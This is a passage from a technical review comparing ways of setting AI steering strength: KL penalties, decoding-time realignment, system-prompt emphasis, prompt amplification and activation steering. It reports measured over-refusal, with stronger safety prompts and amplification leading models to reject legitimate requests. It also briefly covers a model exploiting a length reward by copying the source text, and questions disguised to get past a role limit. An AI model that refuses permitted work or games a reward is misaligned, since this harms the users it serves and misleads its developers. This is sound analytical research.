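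The tilt formula suggests another reason. If right answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, an ideal optimiser multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(1/β). At β = 0.1, a one-in-five success rate on a problem rises to almost 100 per cent, but a rate of one in a million rises to only 2 per cent. At β = 0.04, both rise to almost 100 per cent. A moderate β can therefore limit a model on the hardest problems while making little difference on easier ones. Lowering β from 0.04 to 0.001 hardly changes the ideal result, so any benefit must come from the training process, such as faster learning.

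The consistency study trained models to give matching answers to differently worded versions of a question. For short factual questions, it also rewarded accuracy and set the KL coefficient, β, to 0. On the TriviaQA test, a Llama model's accuracy rose from 56 to 77 per cent. A smaller Qwen model improved from 42 to 51.5 per cent even when it was rewarded only for agreement between answers.

Long answers are riskier because a model could get the full reward for agreement by giving the same useless reply every time, so the study used β = 0.05 for them. Agreement rose on both sets of questions. Accuracy, as rated by a judge model, fell from 61 to 59 per cent on one set and rose from 74 to 78 per cent on the other. The models evidently did not collapse into giving one useless reply, but the KL penalty may not be the reason, because the study doesn't compare them with models trained at β = 0.

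Setting β to 0 still leaves other restraints in place. PPO and GRPO limit how much each update can gain by moving an output's probability away from its value under a recent version of the model. Gao and colleagues trained most of their models at β = 0 and found that PPO's limit slowed the drift from the starting model. It also seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, for reasons they could not explain.

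This limit controls how fast the model drifts but not how far it drifts in total. Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates, so training for twice as long would roughly quadruple it. The number of updates and the learning rate then take over much of β's role in limiting how far the model moves, so a developer who sets β to 0 still chooses a strength by deciding when to stop training.

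Checkable answers replace the KL penalty only as protection against errors in a learned reward model. A check on the final answer doesn't cover the reasoning, the writing style or the model's performance on other tasks, all of which can change during training. It also doesn't stop the model from losing alternative ways to solve a problem. The penalty is most clearly unnecessary when the check covers everything that matters and one good solution is enough.

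### Sweeping strength without retraining

Decoding-time realignment (DeRa) is the logit-mixing method described earlier. For a model trained at β = 0.1, setting λ to 2 approximates training at β = 0.05, and setting λ to 0.5 approximates training at β = 0.2.

Liu and colleagues, who introduced DeRa, compared it with models they had actually retrained. Their simplest task rewarded summaries whose length fell within a fixed range. At each strength, the mixed and retrained models earned similar rewards and produced similar ranges of lengths. A model could exploit this narrow reward by copying the source text and cutting it off at the right length. The quality of the summaries fell as the length reward rose.

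They then trained a model to summarise Reddit posts at β = 0.1 and used DeRa to imitate values from 0.2 down to 0.01. A larger model judged the summaries of 1,000 posts. The mixed and retrained models had similar win rates, even at λ = 10. Both sets of results showed that the original penalty was too strong, since some values below 0.1 gave better summaries.

As in the credit-card example, high λ damaged the output when a PaLM 2 model had to rewrite arguments for and against a policy as natural prose without adding claims. At λ close to 0, the model added claims. At λ = 2 it kept to the arguments it was given, and at λ = 5 it copied them word for word and inserted stray characters.

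DeRa's results are approximate because the method normalises token by token, as discussed earlier, and assumes that the trained model is close to the ideal tilt for its own β. Averaging the two models' weights avoids running both, but performs worse. Liu and colleagues suggest using DeRa to find promising values of β and then retraining only at those. This search doesn't work with a model trained at β = 0, because dividing zero by any λ still gives zero. One can still mix that model's logits with the reference model's, but λ no longer corresponds to a value of β.

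DeRaDiff extends the method to image generators. At each denoising step, the reference model and the trained model each predict a bell curve for the slightly cleaner picture. The mixture is also a bell curve. If the two predictions have the same variance, its centre is

(1 − λ) × reference centre + λ × trained centre

Manujith and colleagues tested DeRaDiff on the six SDXL models in the table above, using each in turn to imitate the others. When λ was between 0 and 1, which imitates training that moves the model less, the average error was 0.15 per cent for PickScore, 0.27 per cent for HPS v2 and 0.43 per cent for the CLIP score. These errors are small, but the retrained models' CLIP scores span only 0.0012 from β = 1,000 to β = 10,000, which is less than the average CLIP error of 0.0016. DeRaDiff therefore can't reliably rank these settings by CLIP score.

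DeRaDiff is less accurate when it imitates a smaller β than the one used in training. Starting from the model trained at β = 2,000, it estimated a PickScore of 0.2296 for β = 1,000, lower than the score for β = 10,000. A model actually trained at β = 1,000 scored 0.2314, the best in the sweep. Manujith and colleagues suggest that values of λ above 1 can make the mixture's variance invalid. But when the two models' variances are equal, as in their main theorem, the mixture keeps that variance at any λ. A more likely cause is that the mixture's centre moves beyond both models' predictions, as in strong guidance.

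It is therefore safer to train at a low β and use DeRaDiff to weaken the effect of training than to train at a high β and use it to strengthen the effect. Applying DeRaDiff with λ = 0.25 to the damaged model trained at β = 500 imitates training at β = 2,000. In the paper's example pictures, this restored much of the detail and style of the model actually trained at β = 2,000.

Training SDXL once took about 336 GPU-hours, so testing six values of the KL coefficient would take about 2,000, while DeRaDiff needs only one training run. Each picture then takes more computation to generate, because with guidance DeRaDiff's two models make four predictions at every step, while a single model makes two. Some DeRaDiff images also look different from those of the retrained model, even when the average scores are almost the same.

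## Emphasis in system prompts

A developer who builds on a finished model can't change the β it was trained with, so the easiest way to steer it more strongly is often to rewrite the system prompt. Adding emphasis can mean using a stronger word of degree, such as "drastically" instead of "slightly", making the instruction more explicit with concrete conditions and a rule for doubtful cases, or insisting through capitals, "must" or repetition. Software can also amplify the prompt's effect numerically during decoding, without changing the text. Only amplification has a numerical scale with a neutral value, so most of the evidence on wording comes from comparing a few versions of a prompt rather than tracing a full response curve.

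### Words of degree

In Tabach's experiment, ten words of degree produced only five distinct median answers from Claude Haiku 4.5, but the answers still reflected broad differences in intensity. The five strongest words gave medians between 60 and 70 per cent, and the other five gave 45 or 50 per cent. The rank correlation between a word's intended strength and the answer was 0.845.

Those prompts did not mention how much time the fictional team already spent on innovation. Tabach stated this starting share in 6,000 of the 6,620 runs, with values from 0 to 89 per cent. The differences between words then depended on the starting share. At 0 or 5 per cent, the median answers for weaker and stronger words were about 40 points apart. At 50 per cent the gap was 5 points, and at 75 per cent all ten words gave a median of 80 per cent. The upper limit alone can't explain this, because "drastically"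 could have raised the share from 75 to well above 80.

Tabach concludes that the starting share mattered about ten times as much as the word, since it explained 78 per cent of the variation in rank and the word explained 8 per cent. This ratio exaggerates the difference because the measured outcome, the final share, includes the starting share. Even if a model added a fixed amount for each word, its answers would depend mostly on where it started. The shrinking gap between words is better evidence that their meaning changes. At starting shares of 25 per cent or less, the word explained 65 per cent of the variation and the starting share 12.5 per cent.

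When the starting share was 89 per cent, close to the limit, some stronger words had less effect than weaker ones. The five weaker words always led to a small increase. With "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly", the model left the allocation unchanged in all 30 runs for each word, usually replying that the shares had to add up to 100 per cent. "Dramatically" had the same result in 29 of 30 runs, but its near-synonym "drastically" usually raised the share to about 91 per cent.

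These figures come from runs at temperature 0, where the model nearly always picks its most likely token. Thirty runs of one prompt are therefore close to a single observation, and the exact words that caused inaction may not matter much. The general pattern held at temperature 0.7, where the model took no action in 103 of 300 runs at 89 per cent, compared with 121 at temperature 0.

The study tested only requests for an increase, on one model, which Anthropic has since followed with Haiku 5.5. It did not test people, who might also treat "slightly" and "somewhat" alike. It also did not test a prompt without a word of degree, so the frequent answer of 50 per cent could be the model's response to any request for more, and not its reading of "slightly". When Tabach asked for an exact number, the model set that number, so a developer who knows the amount they want should state it.

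Words of degree can also intensify a feeling instead of an instruction. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put an emotional sentence before medical exam questions, using six emotions and three models. They varied the sentence's strength, as in "I am afraid", "I am very afraid" and "I am extremely afraid". At every strength, accuracy stayed close to what it was without the sentence. Stronger wording slightly lowered accuracy for some combinations of model and emotion, but for others it stayed flat or recovered.

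The position of the emotional sentence also mattered little. On school mathematics problems, a sentence placed before the question changed accuracy by less than 2 percentage points in all four models tested. Paraphrasing the question itself lowered accuracy in every case, by up to 8 points, so the wording of the task had a larger effect than the emotion around it. Zhao and colleagues put the emotion in the user's message and measured accuracy, so their results don't rule out larger effects on tone, or larger effects from emotional wording in a system prompt.

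### Explicitness and the willingness to refuse

A more explicit safety instruction might help a model recognise harmful requests, or it might just make the model refuse more often. Both effects would raise the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, so that share can't distinguish them. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) separates them with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty.

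The method needs two rates: H, the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, and F, the share of safe requests that it refuses. It converts each rate to a position z on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A rate of 50 per cent gives z = 0, a rate of 84 per cent gives about 1, and a rate of 16 per cent gives about −1. Two quantities follow:

discriminability: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

response criterion: c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

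Discriminability is higher when the model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones more cleanly. The criterion describes the overall tendency to refuse, and a lower value means more refusals of both kinds. Suppose a developer tries two changes to a prompt:

| Prompt | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| First change | 93% | 31% | 2 | −0.5 |
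| Second change | 93% | 7% | 3 | 0 |

Both changes raise refusals of unsafe requests from 84 to 93 per cent. The first does so only by making the model refuse more requests of every kind, which nearly doubles refusals of safe requests, while the second makes the model's refusals more accurate.

Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote 72 system prompts covering eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification. They wrote prompts for each priority at three levels of explicitness, with three wordings at each level. A vague prompt might be "Be safety-first when responding." A more explicit one described the kinds of request to refuse, and the most explicit also described what to do in doubtful cases. The researchers ran the same requests under every prompt on 13 models and used a judge model to classify the responses.

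The prompts mainly changed the criterion, which averaged 0.55 with prompts that put answering first and 0.30 with prompts that put refusing first. It was higher with the answering-first prompts in all 13 models. Discriminability changed less, and the direction of the differences varied between models. On average, it was highest (2.46) with prompts that put answering first and lowest (2.25) with prompts that told the model to rely on evidence.

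Greater explicitness had a similar result:

| Explicitness | Discriminability d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 2.36 | 0.51 |
| Explicit | 2.35 | 0.44 |
| Explicit, with a rule for doubtful cases | 2.41 | 0.36 |

The criterion fell at each step, while the changes in discriminability were not statistically significant. For a model with these averages, going from the vague prompt to the most explicit one would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 75 to 80 per cent, and refusals of safe requests from about 4.6 to 5.8 per cent. This trade-off may be worthwhile if harmful answers are much worse than needless refusals.

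The prompt levels differ in content as well as explicitness. Many of the longer prompts mention refusal, while the vague ones do not. For example, a vague prompt for direct answering tells the model to be helpful, while the most explicit version also tells it to refuse clearly harmful requests. Some of the extra refusals may therefore come from this added instruction rather than from clarity. A cleaner test would keep the same instructions and vary only how precisely the prompt defines them.

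The analysis also counts every response other than a refusal as a failure to refuse, so a clarifying question about an unsafe request lowers H just as a harmful answer does. This may be why prompts that asked for clarification had one of the lowest discriminability scores, 2.28, even though asking first can be sensible.

Differences between models were much larger than differences between prompts. Average discriminability ranged from 0.98 for a distilled DeepSeek model to 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with GPT-6 Astra at 3.14 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 2.88. The exact ranking of these three frontier models is unreliable, because each was tested on only 28 to 30 requests, compared with 850 for the ten open-weight models. Gupta and Tanwisuth also compared all 13 models on the same 28 requests, only 8 of which were unsafe. The prompts still affected the criterion more than discriminability in that comparison,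 and also when they left out the frontier models. The main result therefore doesn't depend on the small samples, but it is much better established for open-weight models.

The judge, a small Llama model that saw only the response, is another source of error. Its final labels matched one human rater's for 72 of 105 responses from the frontier models. Most disagreements involved responses that declined the harmful part of a request and offered a safe alternative, which are easy to confuse with refusals.

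Even a clearly stated priority only partly changed behaviour. Across all test items, which included conflicting instructions as well as unsafe requests, the refusal rate rose from 15.5 per cent under other prompts to 20.8 per cent under prompts that prioritised refusing. The rate of clarifying questions rose from 32 to 47 per cent under prompts that asked for them.

Adding more rules can also make a prompt harder to follow. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) added between 1 and 20 rules to the system prompt of a text adventure game, each requiring the model to write a specific text under a specific condition. The rules didn't conflict and the test contained no attacks. All five models followed a few rules reasonably well, but their pass rates approached zero as the number of rules grew. The models were from the generation of GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, so current models can probably handle more rules.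 Still, the test suggests that making one instruction more explicit may make a model less likely to follow the others.

### Capitals, "must" and repetition

Forceful wording was once a common remedy for models that ignored instructions. But Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting best practices*, warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt than earlier models did. A prompt written to make an older model use a tool more often may therefore make these models use it too often. The guide suggests replacing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." with "Use this tool when..." and advises against instructions such as using a tool whenever in doubt.

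A plausible reading is that the newer models reach a given effect at a lower strength, so an old prompt now has too strong an effect. However, Anthropic doesn't publish measurements of tool use under the two wordings. Several of the guide's own sample prompts still contain "NEVER" or "MUST", including one that tells a coding model to read a file before answering questions about it, so the advice isn't a general ban on capitals.

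The guide recommends giving a reason instead of only a prohibition. Instead of "NEVER use ellipses", a prompt can explain that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce ellipses. The explanation could help the model apply the rule to other hard-to-pronounce symbols, which capitals alone would not do.

Prompt wording has no effect on some behaviour. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Fable 5.2 still thought first at medium effort or above when instructed to answer directly without deliberating. Effort is a separate setting for how much work the model puts into a response, and Anthropic advises developers to lower it instead.

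Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed more than 80 per cent of the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding tool, for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Earlier models had sometimes needed the same instruction in both the system prompt and a tool's description, but the company could delete the repeats for the newer models. It also found that strict rules clashed. For example, a single request could contain both an instruction to leave documentation as appropriate and the instruction "DO NOT add comments".

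This is useful evidence that much of the old prompt was unnecessary, but it doesn't isolate the effect of insistent wording. Anthropic removed rules, examples and repetition together, and moved some instructions into files that the model loads as needed. Coding evaluations also mostly measure whether the code works, so they might not detect changes in things like comment style, which the deleted rules were meant to control.

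Controlled tests have found little benefit from emphatic wording, though they use small, older models. Dong and colleagues wrote five versions of the system prompts for IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas or writing at least 300 words. With a version that used "DO NOT" and "MUST" in capitals, Qwen-2.5-7B followed 62.6 per cent of the instructions under strict marking. The other four versions scored between 56.8 and 63.8 per cent, including 62.5 for a numbered list without capitals. The versions also differ in layout and opening sentence, so the comparison can't measure the effect of capitals precisely, but it shows no sign of a large one.

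Kim, Kang and Kim (2026), in *SyRuP*, tested whether it helps to mark off the whole system prompt with asterisks or quotation marks. On IFEval, here scored by the share of prompts whose instructions the model followed completely, the results were mixed:

| Model | Unmarked | Asterisks | Quotation marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.5% | 28.4% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 62.3% | 62.3% | 60.1% |
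| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3% | 66.6% | 63.3% |

With 541 prompts, differences this small could easily be noise. A second test scored from 1 to 5 how well responses matched preferences described in the system prompt. Asterisks raised the smallest Qwen model's score from 3.25 to 3.56 but made no difference to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, which scored 4.36 both with and without them. Such marks may therefore help a weak model follow its instructions but add nothing for a model that already follows them well. Neither study varied how often the prompt repeated an instruction, so the only evidence on repetition is Anthropic's experience with its own product.

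### Amplifying a prompt during decoding

Amplification replaces stronger wording with a number, κ, which exaggerates the difference between the logits under the custom system prompt and those under a default one. Dong and colleagues tested κ = 0 (no amplification), 1 and 2 on five open-weight models. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Test | κ = 0 | κ = 1 | κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
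| Follows checkable instructions (strict) | 71.8% | 80.3% | 76.7% |
| Accepts questions within its role | 98.9% | 72.5% | 43.9% |
| Refuses questions outside its role | 17.9% | 60.6% | 80.7% |
| Refuses disguised questions outside its role | 1.4% | 15.4% | 30.4% |
| Maths accuracy when told to be a strong student | 83.5% | 75.5% | 65.5% |
| Maths accuracy when told to be a weak student | 43.0% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

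Instruction-following rose and then fell in all five models as κ increased. At κ = 1, the gain was 8.5 points for Llama but only 1.1 to 2.5 points for the others, and the average across all five was 3.1. (Dong and colleagues give the average as 5.2, which doesn't match their table.) At κ = 2, every model except Llama followed instructions less well than with no amplification.

The rows about roles come from a test in which the system prompt gives the model a narrow job, such as medical assistant, and tells it to refuse everything else. Without amplification, Llama answered most questions outside its job. Amplification made it refuse many more of them, but also made it turn away users it was supposed to help. Dong and colleagues write that acceptance of legitimate questions stays stable or even increases. Their own table shows it falling at each step in all five models:

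| Model | κ = 0 | κ = 1 | κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3% | 36.5% | 25.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 88.8% | 83.8% | 75.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 90.4% | 79.9% | 73.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.9% | 72.5% | 43.9% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 80.3% | 66.0% | 61.0% |

The study's combined score, the harmonic mean of acceptance within the role and refusal outside it, partly obscures this loss. For Llama, the score rose from 17.6 to 49.9 at κ = 1, even though the assistant now rejected more than a quarter of the questions it was built to answer.

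Signal detection can also separate the two effects here. If a refused question outside the role counts as a hit, and any legitimate question not accepted counts as a false alarm, Llama's criterion falls from 1.6 at κ = 0 to −0.5 at κ = 2, and its discriminability falls from 1.4 to 0.7. In the other four models, the criterion falls by 0.6 to 0.7, while discriminability changes by less than 0.2. Numerical amplification therefore made the models more likely to refuse without consistently making them better at choosing what to refuse, much as more explicit wording did in the study by Gupta and Tanwisuth.

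### The importance of the comparison prompt

Amplification exaggerates every difference between the two prompts, including ones the developer doesn't want. Dong and colleagues therefore also tried replacing the default prompt with one that describes the behaviour to avoid. For the role test, this prompt described an overly helpful assistant that answers every question regardless of its role.

This changed the trade-off substantially. At κ = 3 with the negative prompt, Llama refused 63 per cent of questions outside its role and accepted 96 per cent of those within it. At κ = 1 with the default prompt, it refused 61 per cent of those outside its role but accepted only 73 per cent of those within it. Because the refusal rates are nearly equal, a stretched scale can't explain the difference in acceptance. Discriminability rose by 0.4 to 0.8 in all five models between κ = 0 and κ = 3.

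The improvement doesn't extend to questions disguised to get past the role. Refusals of disguised questions fell in four of the five models between κ = 0 and κ = 3, although Dong and colleagues describe the negative prompt as particularly helpful with such questions. In Qwen-2.5-14B, refusals fell from 45 to 35 per cent. In Llama, the fifth model, they rose only from 1.4 to 4.8 per cent, compared with 30 per cent at κ = 2 under the default prompt. A developer who expects users to try to trick the assistant would therefore need to test disguised questions separately.

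The tests with imaginary students show how much the useful strength can depend on the request. Qwen-2.5-14B still solved 91 per cent of maths problems when told to be a weak student. At κ = 1 this fell to 31.5 per cent, while its accuracy as a strong student fell only from 92.5 to 90 per cent. At κ = 2 the strong student's accuracy fell to 75.5 per cent, so the extra amplification damaged an ability the prompt asked for. Accuracy doesn't measure whether the weak student makes the kinds of mistakes real students make, which matters if the purpose is to train teachers.

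Amplification can also overshoot a target. Dong and colleagues asked the models to write like people of different ages and estimated the school grade needed to read each essay. For an 18-year-old writer, the target was grade 12. With one version of the prompt, essays by Qwen-2.5-14B went from grade 15.9 at κ = 0 to 12.2 at κ = 2. With another version, they went from 14.4 to 9.9 at κ = 1 and 9.1 at κ = 2, so text that had been too difficult became too simple. The method moves the output further in the direction the prompt already pushes it, but has no mechanism for stopping at the target.

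Even so, amplification made the exact wording matter less. Across the five versions of the IFEval prompt for Qwen-2.5-7B, scores differed by up to 7.0 points without amplification (κ = 0) and by up to 3.6 at κ = 1. Amplification raised scores by 1.2 to 11.6 points, with the largest gain for the version that scored worst without it. The version with "DO NOT" and "MUST" gained 4.6 points, so amplification helped even when the prompt already used capitals for emphasis.

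### Which models benefit

Kim and colleagues amplify the system prompt in the same way as part of a larger method, with a neutral placeholder as the comparison prompt. On the preference test, amplification alone raised the score of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 3.25 to 3.68. Adding a small trained network that rates how well each candidate token fits the system prompt raised it to 3.95. With both, the score was highest at an amplification strength of 2 and dropped slightly at 3.

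That peak comes at a higher κ than on IFEval, where all five models did better at κ = 1 than at κ = 2. The tests measure different things, but the method by Kim and colleagues also chooses only among the ten most likely tokens under the system prompt, so strong amplification can't bring in a token that makes no sense there. Mu and colleagues used a similar filter in earlier experiments with amplified system prompts and found modest gains.

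The benefit also depends on how well training has taught the model to follow system prompts. Mu and colleagues found that amplification improved Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on most of their tests. After they trained the same model on pairs of better and worse responses to realistic system prompts, amplification added little or nothing. This suggests that amplification partly makes up for weak training, which would fit Anthropic's observation that newer models need less forceful instructions.

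These amplification experiments used small or medium-sized models, most of them from 2024, so they don't show how much a current frontier model would gain. Amplification also requires access to the logits for every candidate token, which usually means running an open-weight model. It roughly doubles the computation, because the model processes every token under both prompts. Kim and colleagues measured 49 milliseconds per token with amplification and 24 without it, while marking the prompt with asterisks added no delay.

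## Do the settings degrade in the same way?

Most studies of steering strength vary one setting at a time, so it is hard to tell whether one setting does more damage than another. A few experiments try two settings on the same task. A fair test compares the loss of quality at equal control, because a setting that hardly changes the output will usually look harmless.

### Auto Steer against prompting

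*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) compares prompting with Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire. The user types a short request such as "be funny". Auto Steer generates examples with and without that behaviour and finds internal features that distinguish them. It then changes the values of those features while the model writes.

Two Llama models answered 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject, under 14 requested behaviours that included being humorous, technical and misleading. GPT-4o-mini rated behaviour and coherence from 1 to 5:

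| Model | Method | Behaviour | Coherence | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | No request | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64% |
| Llama 8B | Prompt | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66% |
| Llama 8B | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46% |
| Llama 8B | Both | 3.86 | 2.5 | 53% |
| Llama 70B | No request | 3.09 | 4.9 | 86% |
| Llama 70B | Prompt | 3.11 | 4.9 | 87% |
| Llama 70B | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73% |
| Llama 70B | Both | 3.33 | 4.4 | 79% |

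Prompting preserved accuracy, while Auto Steer scored 20 points lower than prompting on the smaller model and 13 points lower on the larger one. But the two methods did not achieve equal control. On the larger model, the prompt raised the behaviour score by only 0.02, a change too small to put accuracy at much risk. Sprejer and colleagues tested Auto Steer only at its default strength, and a weaker setting might have matched the prompt's control with a much smaller loss of accuracy.

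On the smaller model, combining Auto Steer with the prompt produced more of the behaviour than Auto Steer alone, with better coherence and accuracy. Adding the prompt therefore improved the trade-off, a conclusion that holds even though the amount of control was not equal. On the larger model, the combination changed behaviour less and did less damage, which may simply be because the steering was weaker.

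The averages also mix very different requests. Answers to exam questions already scored 4.9 for being professional, so steering could add almost nothing. Humour started at 1.0, and Auto Steer typically raised traits that started this low to between 4 and 5. Steering the smaller model towards humour reduced its accuracy to 32 per cent and its coherence to 1.4. Some of this drop in accuracy may not reflect lost knowledge, because the study marked responses wrong if they lacked the required answer tag, and incoherent responses often lacked it.

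*What Can We Actually Steer?* found a similar gap. Coherence averaged 49 under steering and about 88 under prompting. Relevance to the topic averaged 44 under steering, compared with 79 and 82 under two kinds of prompt. Steering matched or beat prompting on personality traits and misaligned behaviour but did much worse at imitating public figures. The coherence and relevance averages pool all the behaviours, so they don't show whether steering did as much damage where it worked as where it failed.

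Part of the gap may arise because a steering vector usually acts on every token, whereas a prompt adds a few tokens once. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, steering one existing token changes the output of an attention head (a component that gathers information from earlier tokens) exactly as adding one prompt token would. Across four models and five tasks, steering briefly, sometimes at a single token, often preserved more capability than steering throughout, with comparable control. The trade-offs between control and capability were competitive with those of prompting.

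### An injected mood against a written one

Psychologists sometimes induce a mood by asking people to write about an event, such as a time they felt grateful. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (Fan, 2026) tested whether a steering vector could replace this writing task. Llama-3.1-8B played 100 personas based on real survey participants. In one version, the model wrote about a grateful or a neutral event and then filled in a questionnaire. In the other, it filled in the questionnaire without writing first, with a gratitude vector added at three middle layers.

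The questionnaire began with a manipulation check, which asks whether the intended feeling is present. It then measured elevation, a closely related feeling of being uplifted, and empathic concern, which is less closely related. All scores run from 1 to 7:

| Condition | Gratitude check | Elevation | Empathic concern | Usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral writing | 3.75 | 3.12 | 6.49 | 100% |
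| Grateful writing | 4.85 | 3.70 | 6.51 | 100% |
| No writing, α = 0 | 3.85 | 3.51 | 6.07 | 100% |
| No writing, α = 1.8 | 3.97 | 3.73 | 6.33 | 100% |
| No writing, α = 2.5 | 4.55 | 4.48 | 6.25 | 100% |
| No writing, α = 3.2 | 5.72 | 5.55 | 6.61 | 97% |
| No writing, α = 3.9 | 6.19 | 6.01 | 6.56 | 72% |

The manipulation check and elevation rose at every step, but empathic concern moved up and down without a clear trend. Similarly, in a second experiment that tested feeling a lack of control, the sense of control fell steadily and fatigue rose steadily, while the desire for predictability barely changed until the strongest setting, where it dropped. Usable answers fell to 77 per cent at that setting, and the averages there leave out the failed responses, so they may not represent the whole group.

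This experiment allows a comparison at equal control. Fan estimates that the vector matches the effect of grateful writing on the manipulation check at α of about 2.7. Interpolating between the neighbouring rows gives an elevation of about 4.8 at that strength, compared with 3.7 after grateful writing. Skipping the writing raises elevation by itself, but after subtracting each version's own baseline, elevation still rises by 1.3 with the vector and 0.6 with the writing, so the vector had about twice the side effect for the same effect on the manipulation check.

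Nearly all answers were still usable at that strength, so general breakdown can't explain the difference. The vector's content is a likelier cause. Fan built the vector from people's grateful and neutral texts, together with the instructions that prompted them, so it probably captures topic and wording as well as feeling.

### Steering against reinforcement learning

Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, put prompting, steering and reinforcement learning on the same task, which was to make models write less toxic text. Their own method, LinEAS, shifts and rescales activations at many layers and trains all of these changes together. The results for Gemma 2 2B on 2,546 test prompts were:

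| Method | Toxic completions | Perplexity on Wikipedia | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 14.8 | 53.0% |
| Prompt asking for non-toxic text | 12.3% | 14.8 | 53.2% |
| Steering vector, middle layer | 14.0% | 14.9 | 51.5% |
| Steering vectors, all layers | 2.4% | 23.5 | 26.9% |
| LinEAS | 4.0% | 15.5 | 52.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.5% | 15.4 | 52.6% |

LinEAS and reinforcement learning reached nearly equal control here and lost nearly equal amounts of quality. This suggests that how well the change is chosen matters more than whether it is made to activations or weights. The evidence is limited, because reinforcement learning removed much more toxicity than LinEAS on a larger Qwen model. Reinforcement learning also had an unfair advantage, since its reward came from the same classifier that measured the result.

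Applying steering vectors at all layers removed even more toxicity, but mostly by making the text incoherent. On a DeepSeek model, toxic completions fell to 0.3 per cent, while perplexity rose above 1,000. Rodríguez and colleagues reject such results because random sentences are also non-toxic.

### One strength for text and images

LinEAS builds on activation transport (AcT), a method that works on both language and image models. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, record each neuron's values on ordinary examples and on examples of the target. They sort both lists and fit a straight line T that converts ordinary values into target values. The strength λ sets how far each activation a moves towards its converted value:

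new activation = (1 − λ) × a + λ × T(a)

Suppose a neuron averages 1 on ordinary prompts and 3 on prompts for watercolours, where its values also vary twice as much. The line is then T(a) = 2a + 1. At λ = 1, a value of 1 moves to 3 and a value of 1.5 moves to 4. At λ = 0.5, the same values move to 2 and 2.75. A steering vector at full strength would add 2 to both values.

Unlike a raw steering coefficient, λ = 1 has a definite meaning. It moves the activations all the way to the target distribution, at least approximately and one neuron at a time. The best strengths in the 2024 experiments show the benefit. They compare AcT with ITI-C, an ordinary steering method that takes its direction from a classifier:

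| Task | Model | Best λ, AcT | Best strength, ITI-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less toxic text | Gemma 2 2B | 1 | 8 |
| Less toxic text | Llama 3 8B | 1 | 3 |
| More truthful answers | Both | 1 | 2 |
| Text about a chosen concept | Gemma 2 2B | about 1 | about 5 |
| Pictures in a chosen style | SDXL | 1 | 2 |
| Pictures in a chosen style | FLUX.1 | 1 | 1 |

At λ = 1, a judge found the chosen concept in 87 per cent of sentences. On SDXL, the share of pictures in the chosen style rose from about 12 to 95 per cent, while the pictures kept about 80 per cent of their similarity to the original prompt. The losses have no common unit, so these figures can't show whether full strength reduces quality as much in text as in images.

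The same λ doesn't produce the same share of the full effect, either. Maiorca, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTransport*, trained a small network to predict LinEAS-style changes for new concepts from a description. They compared λ with written percentages, such as "50% watercolour style", for 32 styles on two image generators. The scores measure similarity between the picture and the name of the style:

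| Generator and method | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMD2, written percentage | 0.281 | 0.289 | 0.289 | 0.286 | 0.294 |
| DMD2, λ | 0.196 | 0.202 | 0.225 | 0.263 | 0.307 |
| FLUX.2 klein, written percentage | 0.239 | 0.279 | 0.280 | 0.279 | 0.275 |
| FLUX.2 klein, λ | 0.178 | 0.181 | 0.187 | 0.214 | 0.248 |

Half strength produced 26 per cent of the full rise on DMD2 and only 13 per cent on FLUX.2 klein. Above λ = 1, the concept became less common in the text experiments and perplexity rose quickly. In images from DMD2, the style kept getting stronger up to at least λ = 1.5, but the images followed the rest of the prompt less and less closely. A λ of 1 is thus a good place to start in both kinds of model, but other values don't have the same effect in both.

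Writing a percentage in the prompt added the style but couldn't set an intermediate amount. Even a prompt for "0%" of a style produced it, and on DMD2 naming the style accounted for 87 per cent of the total effect of prompting. On FLUX.2 klein, written requests still scored higher than λ at every percentage.

Maiorca and colleagues also asked people whether a steered or a prompted picture showed the style better. When both pictures followed the prompt and the judges had a preference, they chose the steered one 30 times out of 41. But as with Auto Steer, more control came with a greater loss. Judges found steered pictures faithful to the prompt 42 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for prompted ones.

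### Four patterns across the settings

The results for each setting compare as follows:

| Setting | Small increases | Control at high strength | Best middle value | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance scale | Better prompt match and often better FID | Prompt match levels off | Usual, but its position depends on the score | Pictures for one prompt look alike |
| Steering coefficient | Cheap for some traits, useless for others | Levels off, or falls as text collapses | Usual, but missing for some traits | The prompt stops mattering |
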